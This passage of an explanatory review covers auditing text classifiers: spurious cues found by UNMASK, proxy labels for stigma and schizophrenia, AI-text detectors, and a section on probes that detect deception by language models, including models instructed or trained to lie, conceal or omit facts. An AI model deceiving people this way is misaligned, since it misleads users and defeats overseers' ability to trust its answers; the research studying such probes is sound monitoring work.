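Sentiment ranks first for both labels, but only by 0.05 and 0.04, and none of the similarities is high. The supposedly positive label is closer to "anger" than to "joy". The comparison also could not have revealed a task outside the five. A classifier that separates customer complaints from other messages might well divide the example sentences in the same way.

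Sentiment is still a sensible guess, mainly because of the sentences themselves. Running the classifier on a few hundred film reviews with known ratings would be a much stronger test and would take minutes.

### Writing suspicions as code

UNMASK looks for cues instead of meanings, and it needs the training data as well as the classifier's scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so anyone who runs the code on the same examples gets the same results. For example, when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, one rule returns true if the two sentences share more than two distinct words.

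A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the pipeline then merges near-duplicates. These steps left 172 of 625 candidates for language inference and 223 of 1,695 for Civil Comments.

The statistical filter works on 5,000 training examples. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 possible associations, and about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by chance. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires each association to reappear in held-out examples, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. It also drops any rule that is true of more than 90% of a label's examples, because such a pattern is probably part of the label's definition. It ranks the remaining rules by the strength of the association, how many of the label's examples they cover, and how often they predict the label correctly, then keeps the top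 ten.

These ten are cues in the data, and the classifier may not use them. A quick screen compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label with and without the cue. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the cue, under instructions not to swap in a near-synonym. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the original label. If the label is unchanged, the pair enters the test:

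effect = average of [P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)]

UNMASK counts a cue as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. One full run for language inference cost less than $10.

### What UNMASK found

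The ten rules for language inference cover three kinds of cue. Three rules measure shared words, six look for negations or absolute words such as "never" and "always", and one compares sentence lengths. Researchers already knew about all three kinds, so the test showed that UNMASK could rediscover known cues.

Grouping the rules this way also makes the difference between the models look smaller. The three rules that only BERT relied on are all about negations or absolute words, and RoBERTa relied on two other rules of that kind, so both models used all three kinds of cue. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to the three rules, which is a little strong, since one of the tests had only 47 pairs of texts. The rule that failed on both models had 27 pairs, and they calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

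On Civil Comments, the two models were almost identical. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of "toxic" fell when the edits removed each cue.

| Cue | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory words such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Words about racism or supremacy | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Words for sexual orientation | 49.4 | 47.6 |
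| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| Religious words | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

The middle rows overlap heavily because several of the rules match "black" and "white", and the edits usually removed all the cues in a comment at once. The order of these rows therefore means little. A stricter test on BERT removed one cue and left the others in place. Nine of the ten cues still had a clear effect, but interjections did not.

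Jigsaw's researchers had suspected identity terms since 2017, so the less familiar findings are "you" and interjections. Still, UNMASK found six of the eight identity groups annotated in this version of the data (all but "male" and "female") without access to the annotations. Simple counting did much worse, as the ten single words that best predicted "toxic" were all insults and none named a group.

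Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained each classifier's last layer on data in which toxic and non-toxic comments were equally common with and without each cue. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of the eight groups. For BERT, the lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. This is good evidence that the list as a whole is useful, but it doesn't show that every cue on it is a shortcut. Balancing the data on the ten insults alone also raised the lowest accuracy, to 65%.

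Removing words like "excellent" had no effect on the film reviews, which included one set of long reviews and one set of sentences averaging 19 words. The result is more surprising for the short sentences, because they give a classifier few other words to use. However, the test covered only five cues there and used one training run of one model.

UNMASK can find only cues that a short piece of code can detect. A rule can count exclamation marks or look for a list of words, but it can't recognise sarcasm or a topic that people describe in many ways. The rules also reflect the biases of the language model that writes them. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, eight of the ten cues for language inference stayed the same. Both models were probably trained on much of the research on shortcuts, which helps them rediscover known cues but may not help them find unknown ones.

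Less familiar cues turned up in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses that developers use to test reward models. Among responses to mathematics questions, those with mismatched brackets were more likely to be preferred. In another part of the collection, responses that named a Harry Potter school house were also more likely to be preferred. These are patterns in the data, since Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model here. *RewardExplainer* (2026) goes beyond the data by training a language model to explain a reward model's choices, with feedback from edits that add or remove a feature.

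The strongest association in RewardBench2 was between refusing a request involving personal information and being the preferred response, with an odds ratio of 161. Nearly every such refusal in the held-out examples was preferred. UNMASK lists this association as spurious, but refusing may have been the right answer.

### Is "idiot" a shortcut?

The largest effect in the Civil Comments table has the same problem. Calling someone an idiot is rude, but UNMASK puts "idiot" and "stupid" on the same list as "black" and "christian".

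Other research mostly counts insults as part of toxicity. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) lists "insult" among the dataset's categories, alongside threats and obscenity. The instructions in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* include insults in toxicity and define them as "insulting, inflammatory, or negative" comments towards a person or group. In a rating study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants marked 89% of the comments they found very toxic as insults.

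Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, reached the opposite verdict from UNMASK on the same words. They asked two people to sort strongly predictive words into genuine and spurious, and the two agreed on 96% of them. They then looked for sentences that were nearly identical except for one of these words. In film reviews, for example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", and the two had opposite labels, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. They used many such matches to train a small classifier to predict the human judgments. For online comments, the five words it rated most genuine were "idiot", "stupid", "idiots", "stupidity" and "moron", which the people had also judged genuine.

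Its AUC on these comments was 0.82, so statistics can help extend human judgements to new words. But Wang and Culotta first needed people to judge 113 words, and UNMASK has no equivalent step. Its only judgement of whether a cue is spurious comes from GPT-4o, when it proposes the cue. The statistical filter then tests only whether the cue goes with the label, and the edits test only whether the classifier uses it. The rule against patterns that cover more than 90% of a label's examples is meant to remove parts of the label's definition, but it can't remove "idiot", because many rude comments don't contain that word.

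### Why statistics cannot settle it

Suppose that 8% of 10,000 comments are toxic. "Idiot" appears in 100 comments and "gay" in a different 100, and 60 comments in each group are toxic. The odds ratio is about 19 for both words. "Idiot" is associated with the toxic label because raters find the word insulting, while "gay" is associated with it because hostile people often write about gay people. Because the counts are identical, no calculation based on them can distinguish the two words. If a classifier learned to give both words the same weight, removing either would lower its scores by the same amount, so tests on the classifier wouldn't distinguish them either.

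*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows with a small artificial language that a word can predict a label that doesn't depend on it, as "pizza" would predict positive reviews if most reviewers liked pizza. It also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it. Suppose half of the positive reviews call the food "delicious" and half say it "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones call it "disappointing" and half say it "isn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often in both groups, so its odds ratio is 1, yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of any review that contains it. Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious cue requires knowledge of the task.

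Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to state the missing knowledge. They define two probabilities for a cue and a label, which for toxicity are:

necessity = P(the comment would stop being toxic if another word replaced the cue), for toxic comments that contain the cue

sufficiency = P(the comment would become toxic if someone added the cue), for harmless comments without it

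Necessity and sufficiency both concern the correct label, so people have to judge them. Suppose raters see 100 toxic comments with "idiot" replaced by another word that fits, and find that 60 are no longer toxic. The necessity of "idiot" is then 0.6. If they also see 100 harmless comments with "idiot" added and find that 70 are now toxic, its sufficiency is 0.7. For "gay", the figures might be 0.05 and 0.02. Joshi and colleagues would call "gay" irrelevant to the label, and a classifier should ignore it. "Idiot" is relevant but not enough on its own, since people also write "I felt like an idiot" or quote an insult to object to it.

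UNMASK's verdict therefore has some merit. A classifier that flags every comment containing "idiot" misuses the word, even though the word is part of what it should look for. The remedy for "idiot" also differs from the remedy for "gay", which a developer can safely teach a classifier to ignore. Balancing the data so that "idiot" is as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones would teach the classifier to treat the word as uninformative, although it is highly informative in real comments. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing a relevant cue of this kind from a language model's internal representations made the model considerably less accurate.

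The edits do reveal something about "idiot", but "spurious" is a misleading word for it. An accepted edit has to keep the comment toxic without using another stock insult, so "You're an idiot" might become "You couldn't find your own feet with a map". If the edited comments were as toxic as the originals, a fall of 67 points means that the classifier often misses insults phrased in unusual ways. It would then be failing to catch toxic comments, whereas its reliance on "gay" leads it to flag harmless ones. If the edits made the comments milder, some of the fall was correct. The human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 Civil Comments edits kept their label, but only five of those were for derogatory words, and a comment can become much milder and still count as toxic.

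An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier flags any comment containing "idiot" needs to test it on harmless comments that contain the word, and the choice of comments can decide the result. Joshi and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa wrongly concludes that one sentence follows from another because the two share most of their words. The model was right on 94% of ordinary sentence pairs where that conclusion would be wrong, but on 56% of pairs in a purpose-built set with harder grammar. Both sets test the same cue, but the second also tests whether the model understands the grammar. Similarly, a classifier might handle "I felt like an idiot" correctly and fail on a quoted insult.

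The human judgements also have limits. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, the average insult ratings from the LGBTQ and control rater pools differed by at least one point on a three-point scale for 8.5% of comments, compared with 0.8% for profanity ratings. People can agree far more easily on which words are swear words than on what counts as an insult, so an auditor who asks raters whether "idiot" belongs to toxicity should expect the answer to depend partly on who the raters are.

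## Can a label stand in for a broader category?

Researchers often use an existing label to measure a category that has no good classifier of its own, because the alternative is to collect thousands of new human judgements. Toxicity scores, for example, cost almost nothing, and it seems reasonable to expect them to rise with hate, incivility or prejudice. An auditor can use a few hundred texts to check whether they rise enough to stand in for those categories.

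### How to test a proxy label

The test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the texts of interest and have people label them for the broader category.
2. Score the same texts with the narrower label's classifier.
3. Check the ranking with AUC, then pick a threshold and count how many texts have both labels, only one, or neither.
4. Divide the broader category into subtypes and count the errors in each.
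5. Run an explanation method on the errors to see which cues the classifier followed.

The sample has to be random because an auditor who asks people to label only texts with high toxicity scores will never see the texts the proxy misses.

Subtypes matter because an overall figure can hide a near-total failure on one of them. Suppose a gaming forum wants to know how often its members drive newcomers away. Raters find 100 hostile replies, of which 60 are insults and 40 are polite brush-offs such as "Perhaps try an easier hobby." A toxicity classifier catches 54 of the insults and 4 of the brush-offs, so it catches 58% overall but only 10% of the brush-offs. If the forum then bans insults and members switch to brush-offs, the toxicity scores will fall even though newcomers feel as unwelcome as before. Real services have similar gaps. For example, Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful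 texts in ToxiGen, a dataset with a lot of implicit hate.

Psychologists have long tested questionnaires in a similar way. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different things. A depression questionnaire that gives high scores to everyone with anxiety lacks discriminant validity, even though it may agree with other measures of depression. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair et al., 2026) points out that researchers who measure psychological states from text usually check only whether their model predicts human labels, although they would never publish a questionnaire on so little evidence. One exception it cites is a model that detects paranoia in text. The model's scores rose with clinical ratings of paranoia and fell as measures of anxiety and depression rose, so it probably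 isn't just detecting distress.

### Toxicity as a measure of stigma

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* applies most of this test to toxicity. Its researchers collected 249 excerpts from US news and 221 Reddit posts, each mentioning one of six conditions, such as ADHD, alcoholism or schizophrenia. Psychology professors and doctoral students who specialise in stigma found it in 87 of the 470 texts. The researchers then ran four existing classifiers, including one for toxicity from the makers of Detoxify, on all the texts.

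| Classifier | Association with stigma (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| General sentiment | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Sentiment towards the condition | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Hate speech | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The toxicity figure is a correlation. The other three are √(χ²/470), calculated from the study's χ² statistics. None of the four associations is statistically significant.

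The AUC for toxicity was 0.60. With this many texts, the margin of error is about 0.07 either way, so toxicity scores seem to identify stigmatising texts slightly better than guessing. The correlation doesn't show this clearly because, unlike AUC, it depends on the size of the scores. But an AUC of 0.60 is of little practical use. If the scores in the two groups formed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the stigmatising texts would also flag 36% of the others. The auditor would have about 44 correct flags and 138 wrong ones.

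An AUC of 1 is unrealistic here because the specialists agreed on only 66% of the texts before discussing their disagreements. A fairer comparison is with language models that the researchers asked directly about stigma in May 2026. For a classifier that answers only yes or no, AUC is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The best of these models, GPT-5.5 with examples in its instructions, reached 0.74. Toxicity's improvement over guessing was therefore less than half of that model's.

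A classifier whose label names the intended category can do even worse. The researchers also trained a model on another team's stigma labels, which came from interviews about a fictional character with depression. On the new texts, its average accuracy across the two groups was 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The study reports toxicity results only for stigma as a whole, but the counts for each subtype suggest why toxicity is such a poor proxy for stigma. Only four texts contain bullying or mockery and four express disgust, while 24 contain self-stigma, in which people turn the prejudice on themselves. In one of these, the writer is hopeful about recovering from alcoholism but mentions feeling ashamed. The language models often missed this post, and a toxicity classifier would probably be even less likely to flag it.

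The stigma label also covers accounts of other people's prejudice. In one post, the writer complains that their mother calls their ADHD an excuse. A low toxicity score for this post is correct, because the writer isn't being rude to anyone. In 15 of the 87 texts, the writer only describes stigma they perceived or experienced. An auditor measuring the prejudice that writers express should leave these texts out and recalculate the AUC, which might be higher.

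The choice of texts may also have lowered the AUC. Random sampling found few stigmatising texts, so the researchers added others, including some on which models disagreed. Toxicity might have a higher AUC on ordinary posts, which contain fewer of these difficult cases.

The weak associations are evidence of the stigma label's discriminant validity, because they suggest that it measures something that toxicity, sentiment and hate-speech labels don't.

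### Online behaviour as a measure of illness

Proxies for a medical diagnosis have failed more severely. Researchers who study mental illness on social media rarely have users' medical records, so many have inferred diagnoses from behaviour, such as joining a support forum or announcing a diagnosis. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested such proxies for schizophrenia.

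They selected Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, whom they put in the same category as forum members. They also selected users who had reported a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and two psychiatrists picked out those whose reports seemed genuine. For each of these three groups, they trained a classifier to distinguish its members from similar users who hadn't mentioned schizophrenia. They then tested the classifiers on 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers who had been assessed by clinicians and had shared their social media archives. For comparison, they trained a fourth classifier on other patients and volunteers from the same clinical study.

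| Training label | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the clinical group | Patients recognised (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Reports a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Report that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that did best on its own kind of data did worst on patients. With only 29 people in the clinical group, each AUC could be off by about 0.2, so it isn't clear that the psychiatrists' judgement improved on plain self-reports. The classifier trained on the reports the psychiatrists judged genuine recognised the most patients, but it also flagged all but one of the healthy people.

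Ernala and colleagues used explanations to find out what had gone wrong. Their classifiers simply added up a weight for each word or phrase, so the researchers could read the weights directly. In the classifier trained on the support organisation's followers, "mental health", "help" and "illness" pushed users strongly towards the schizophrenia label, and swear words pushed them away from it. This classifier flagged a healthy person who had blamed being "mentally ill" for a phone setting, and missed a patient who swore a lot. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy classifiers had learned to recognise people who talk openly about schizophrenia, which the patients in their study seldom did. Excluding anyone who mentioned schizophrenia from the comparison group probably made this worse, because it made the topic a very reliable cue.

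Some of the drop in performance may come from the change of platform, since the proxy classifiers were trained on Twitter posts and 99% of the posts from the clinical study came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared the average meaning of the patients' posts on the two sites and found a cosine similarity of 0.98, which they took as evidence that the language was equivalent. But the posts of users who reported a diagnosis also had a similarity of 0.98 to the patients' posts, and the classifier trained on those users still failed. A better check would have been to test the proxy classifiers on all 38 participants who had shared Twitter archives, which was possible because the classifiers had not trained on anyone in the clinical study.

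Later work has accepted the result without repeating the comparison. De Choudhury, who also worked on the 2019 study, summarises it in much the same terms in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025). In *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025), Shani and Stade report that some researchers infer diagnoses from forum membership or self-declarations. Shani and Stade recommend comparing any such proxy with a clinical measure for at least some participants. The clinical measure needs checking too. They note that people's own reports of past depression agree only modestly with structured interviews, and that some depression questionnaires may measure general distress.

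### One kind of lie as a measure of deception

Researchers who want to detect deception by language models also have few good examples, because it is hard to collect many lies that a model tells without being told to. Instructing a model to lie is easy, so they often train a probe on instructed dishonesty and hope it will detect deception in general.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. Their starting probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The same factual statement followed both instructions. They then tried the probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUC averaged 0.69, but ranged from 0.98 on a set where the model was explicitly instructed to lie to 0.37 on a set where the situation put pressure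 on it to lie about facts it knew.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what makes a probe work. They varied the instructions, the facts, the layer of the model and the part of the answer that the probe used. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. In a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions covered many kinds of deception, while the training texts were all factual statements that differed in subject and sentence structure. Even so, a single sentence in the training set-up may cause two "deception probes" to measure quite different things.

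The researchers also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset gave an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best single probe. The 0.80 overestimates performance on new data, because they chose each probe by its score on the same dataset. In a stricter test with one artificial dataset per type, the probe for the matching type was among the top three in 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The types therefore seem to differ, but there are probably fewer than 16 distinct ones. For example, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores.

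The starting probe often mistakenly flagged harmless fiction. It also mistakenly flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, instructed to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out. Telling the truth went against that role, so the probe may have partly measured whether the model was behaving as its role required.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game to separate truth from following instructions. A language model knows a secret number, 0 or 1. It should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival:

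| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be learning either. With a rival they are always opposite, which means that for any probe

AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

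Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth, so the truth could still be read from the activations. Anyone who took the first probe for a truth probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

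The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Probes trained only with allies also don't always get the truth backwards. They scored 0.82 and 0.97 in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was. The game is also very simple. Its prompt states the secret number, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this confusion explains the 0.37 that Natarajan and colleagues found. An auditor could test that explanation by adding conversations to the training data in which honesty conflicts with the role's demands.

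Instructed lies also differ from the lies a model tells without instructions. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on both kinds in Llama 3.1 70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception was 98% accurate on instructed deception, averaged over honest and deceptive answers. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception.

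The gap was much larger when the probes had to tell fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed answers correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. An auditor who saw the 89% and didn't check the subtypes would have missed this failure. Luikham studied only one model, which produced few spontaneous fabrications, and used a language model to decide which spontaneous answers were deceptive. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they are a good reason to test a deception probe on uninstructed lies before relying on it to detect them.

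### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

Checking a classifier against other classifiers avoids the expense of gold labels, but classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored 5 million American political tweets with three toxicity tools. Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation service. These correlations are evidence of convergent validity only if the tools' errors are unrelated.

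Suppose that each tool's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the construct, an error that both tools share, and an error of its own. The correlation between the tools is then the share of the variation that comes from the first two parts together. Two very different situations can produce the same 0.85:

| Construct | Shared error | Own error | Correlation between the tools | Each tool's correlation with the construct |
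|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Toxicity tools are likely to share errors. Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled, so it may have learned the same rater habits and shortcuts as Jigsaw's own Perspective. Tools from different companies can share shortcuts too. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms in five moderation services, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in all five. Shared errors like this make the tools agree more.

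A correlation over all tweets also gives a lot of weight to easy cases. The average Perspective score was only 0.19, so most of the tweets were probably harmless, and any reasonable tool can tell a polite remark from a string of obscenities. The tools could still disagree about most of the borderline tweets. The lower figure for OpenAI's service is also hard to interpret, because the service has no overall toxicity score. Habibi and colleagues used its highest category score instead, which may measure something slightly different.

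An auditor can use a modest number of gold labels to check whether two tools make the same errors. Suppose people judge 1,000 comments to be non-toxic, and each tool wrongly flags 100 of them. If the errors were unrelated, about 10 comments would be flagged by both tools. If 70 are, the tools share most of their errors. Some of these 70 comments may be borderline or mislabeled by the raters, so the auditor should read them, then swap out any identity terms and see whether both tools' scores fall.

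## Does a label encode the same thing on new kinds of text?

The schizophrenia classifiers failed on people who wrote differently from those in their training data. Explanations have a similar weakness, because a ranking of cues depends on the texts used to produce it. An auditor who has explained an "AI-generated" label on student essays doesn't yet know which cues drive it on news reports.

AI-text detectors are a good test case because what they are meant to detect is fairly clear. Apart from mixed cases, either a person or a program wrote a text, whereas people disagree about whether "idiot" makes a comment toxic. If the important cues change from one collection of texts to another, disagreement between raters can't be the reason.

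### Two benchmarks, two explanations

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four types of classifier on each of two public benchmarks and tested every classifier on both. PAN CLEF has about 24,000 training texts (essays, news and fiction), while COLING has about 611,000 English ones, from Reddit posts to scientific papers. The classifiers used 30 measurements of each text, such as its number of paragraphs and how far a compression program can shrink it, rather than its words.

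They scored the results with F1, which combines missed AI texts and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × AI texts caught / (2 × AI texts caught + false alarms + AI texts missed)

The table gives the range over the four classifiers, multiplied by 100. The bottom row follows from the study's counts of human and AI texts.

| | Tested on PAN CLEF | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PAN CLEF | 95.5–97.3 | 67.2–76.6 |
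| Trained on COLING | 78.1–82.8 | 75.5–80.3 |
| Flagging every text | 78.4 | 77.1 |

The detectors trained on PAN CLEF did excellently on PAN CLEF, but worse on COLING than flagging every text would. The detectors trained on COLING did about as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING, but only slightly better than flagging every text would on either benchmark. The best of them wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) in the error analysis. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may have made these detectors more robust, but their similar scores on the two benchmarks may instead come from flagging most texts.

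The SHAP explanations differed too. The PAN CLEF model relied most on the variety of parts of speech, while the COLING model relied mainly on paragraph count and compression. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the peculiarities of each dataset instead of signs of machine authorship.

That is plausible, but some of the difference may be a measurement error. The study defines part-of-speech variety as an entropy, which can't exceed about 6 bits with the few dozen tags that English taggers use. The reported averages are about 2.3 for PAN CLEF and 12 for COLING, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. If the classifiers received these numbers, the PAN CLEF detectors' most important measurement was about five times its usual value on COLING texts. The averaged outputs of the four PAN CLEF detectors also gave an F1 of 94.6 on a third benchmark, so the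 detectors had learned something that worked outside PAN CLEF.

The averages for human and AI texts also show that a cue can change direction:

| Average per text | PAN CLEF, human | PAN CLEF, AI | COLING, human | COLING, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 26.4 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Discourse markers, such as "however" | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Modal verbs per 100 words | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
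| Distinct words / all words | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

AI texts have fewer paragraphs in both benchmarks, so paragraph count gained importance without changing direction. The other three differences reverse between the benchmarks. These are patterns in the data, and only signed SHAP values could show which way a detector used them.

### One detector on news and Wikipedia

Pudasaini and colleagues compared explanations of different classifiers, each trained on its own benchmark. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) applied one detector, a RoBERTa model trained on a broad mixture of human and AI writing, to two kinds of text. This is closer to how a customer uses a detector on a new kind of text.

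The news collection had 1,199 human articles and 3,597 that three open language models wrote from the same headlines. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged one human article (0.08%) and 48% of the AI articles. On introductions to Wikipedia articles, it flagged 87% of the AI texts but also 339 of the 2,000 human ones (17%).

The AUC on news was 0.995, so a lower threshold would have caught far more AI-written articles with few false alarms. Lowering it would also have flagged even more of the human-written Wikipedia texts.

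Morloher and colleagues used SHAP to look for the reasons and named three patterns. The evidence for them is uneven.

The researchers averaged word scores over 50 correctly flagged news articles, and the top words included "If", "interested" and "questions". They call this a "Call-to-Action" syndrome, because language models often end with an offer such as "If you are interested, please reach out". The name fits the words, but the researchers had told the models to write as a community reporter for a neighbourhood app, while the human articles were national news. The detector may therefore be picking up the effects of that instruction, and the same words might not appear in AI articles written for a national paper.

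The researchers attribute some of the missed AI articles to "Specificity Bias". In one article about a trial, the names of people and a courthouse pushed the score towards "human". But the evidence is a handful of examples, and some AI articles that the detector caught are just as specific. One gives a stabbing victim's full name, the stadium and the time of the attack. To test the idea, the researchers could count names in all 1,720 AI articles that the detector caught and all 1,877 that it missed. The threshold was too high for this collection, which may be enough to explain many of the misses.

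The "Wikipedia Paradox" is the idea that formal human writing resembles AI writing because it varies little. In the main example, the words that pushed a human entry towards "AI" were "John", "original" and "an", each with a SHAP score of 0.0149. "John" and "an" don't suggest formality, and the three identical scores may mean that the software scored a group of words together and divided the result equally. Morloher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much the writing varied or combine the word scores from all 339 false positives.

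The rise in false positives is much better supported than the explanation for it. The researchers warn that the two collections are hard to compare because the AI texts in the Wikipedia collection came from a different language model. That difference affects comparisons of the share of AI texts caught, but not of the false-positive rate, which depends only on human texts.

### A cue can stay important and point the other way

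Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, found that a varied vocabulary isn't a universal marker of machine text. They rebuilt a detector from a 2023 competition and added 26 measurements of style, including vocabulary variety, calculated as the number of distinct words divided by the square root of the total number of words.

To find the direction of the measurement's effect, they calculated the correlation r between its value in each text and its signed SHAP value for that text. If r is positive, a more varied vocabulary tends to push a text towards the label.

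| Label | Average size of SHAP value | r |
|---|---|---|
| AI instead of human | 0.031 | +0.48 |
| A particular BLOOM model (three labels) | 0.027 | +0.70 |
| A particular OpenAI model (three labels) | 0.026 | −0.82 |

The sizes are almost the same for both families of language model, but the directions are opposite.

The texts in the last two rows were all machine-written, so they don't show a reversal between human and AI, but they do suggest how one could arise. Suppose that human texts average 7.0 on this measurement, texts from one language model average 7.6, and texts from another average 6.4. A detector trained on the first model's texts would associate a varied vocabulary with AI, while one trained on the second's would associate it with humans.

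The classifier behind the first row also performed badly. It was trained on legal texts, tweets and Wikipedia articles, and tested on news and reviews. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.43 in English and 0.53 in Spanish, while guessing would give about 0.5. SHAP can describe such a classifier accurately, but we learn little from the description about how AI text differs from human text. A version that also used the predictability of each word scored 0.89 in English and 0.87 in Spanish. Vocabulary still pushed that version towards the AI label, but its average SHAP value was smaller, at 0.018.

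El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, seem to disagree. They tested 284 measurements on texts from 30 language models and 10 sources, and vocabulary richness was the only group of measurements that remained useful throughout. However, they tested each group by removing it, retraining the detector and measuring how much performance fell. This shows how much a group contributes but not in which direction, so both findings can be true.

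Their results are also more encouraging than Pudasaini and colleagues'. The average F1 over both labels fell from 0.90 on familiar sources to 0.80 on sources left out of training. It fell from 0.93 to 0.70 on one set of short stories but rose from 0.91 to 0.93 on scientific writing.

Some cues disappear altogether on new kinds of text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a detection competition, describes a feature for stating a final answer that was present in 93.6% of the training texts and none of the test texts. An explanation based on the training texts could rank this feature near the top, although it would be useless on the test texts. A vocabulary measure can have a value for every text and still reverse its association with the label, as one did in Skurla and colleagues' study. The Writerslogic entry treats some closely related measures as independent of the kind of text,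 partly because they always have a value.

### Detectors that respond to "the"

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, took their measurements from sparse autoencoders instead of choosing them by hand. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given word. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a detector built from Google's Gemma 2 and had another language model describe each feature. They kept the features whose descriptions best predicted when the features were active, and trained a simple classifier on those.

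In the version trained on COLING, the two strongest features for "AI" were described as "the word the when appearing frequently" and "the preposition on". Each raised the log-odds of "AI" by about 0.86 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. This doesn't show that "the" is a sign of machine writing in general, or even that the first feature responds to every "the".

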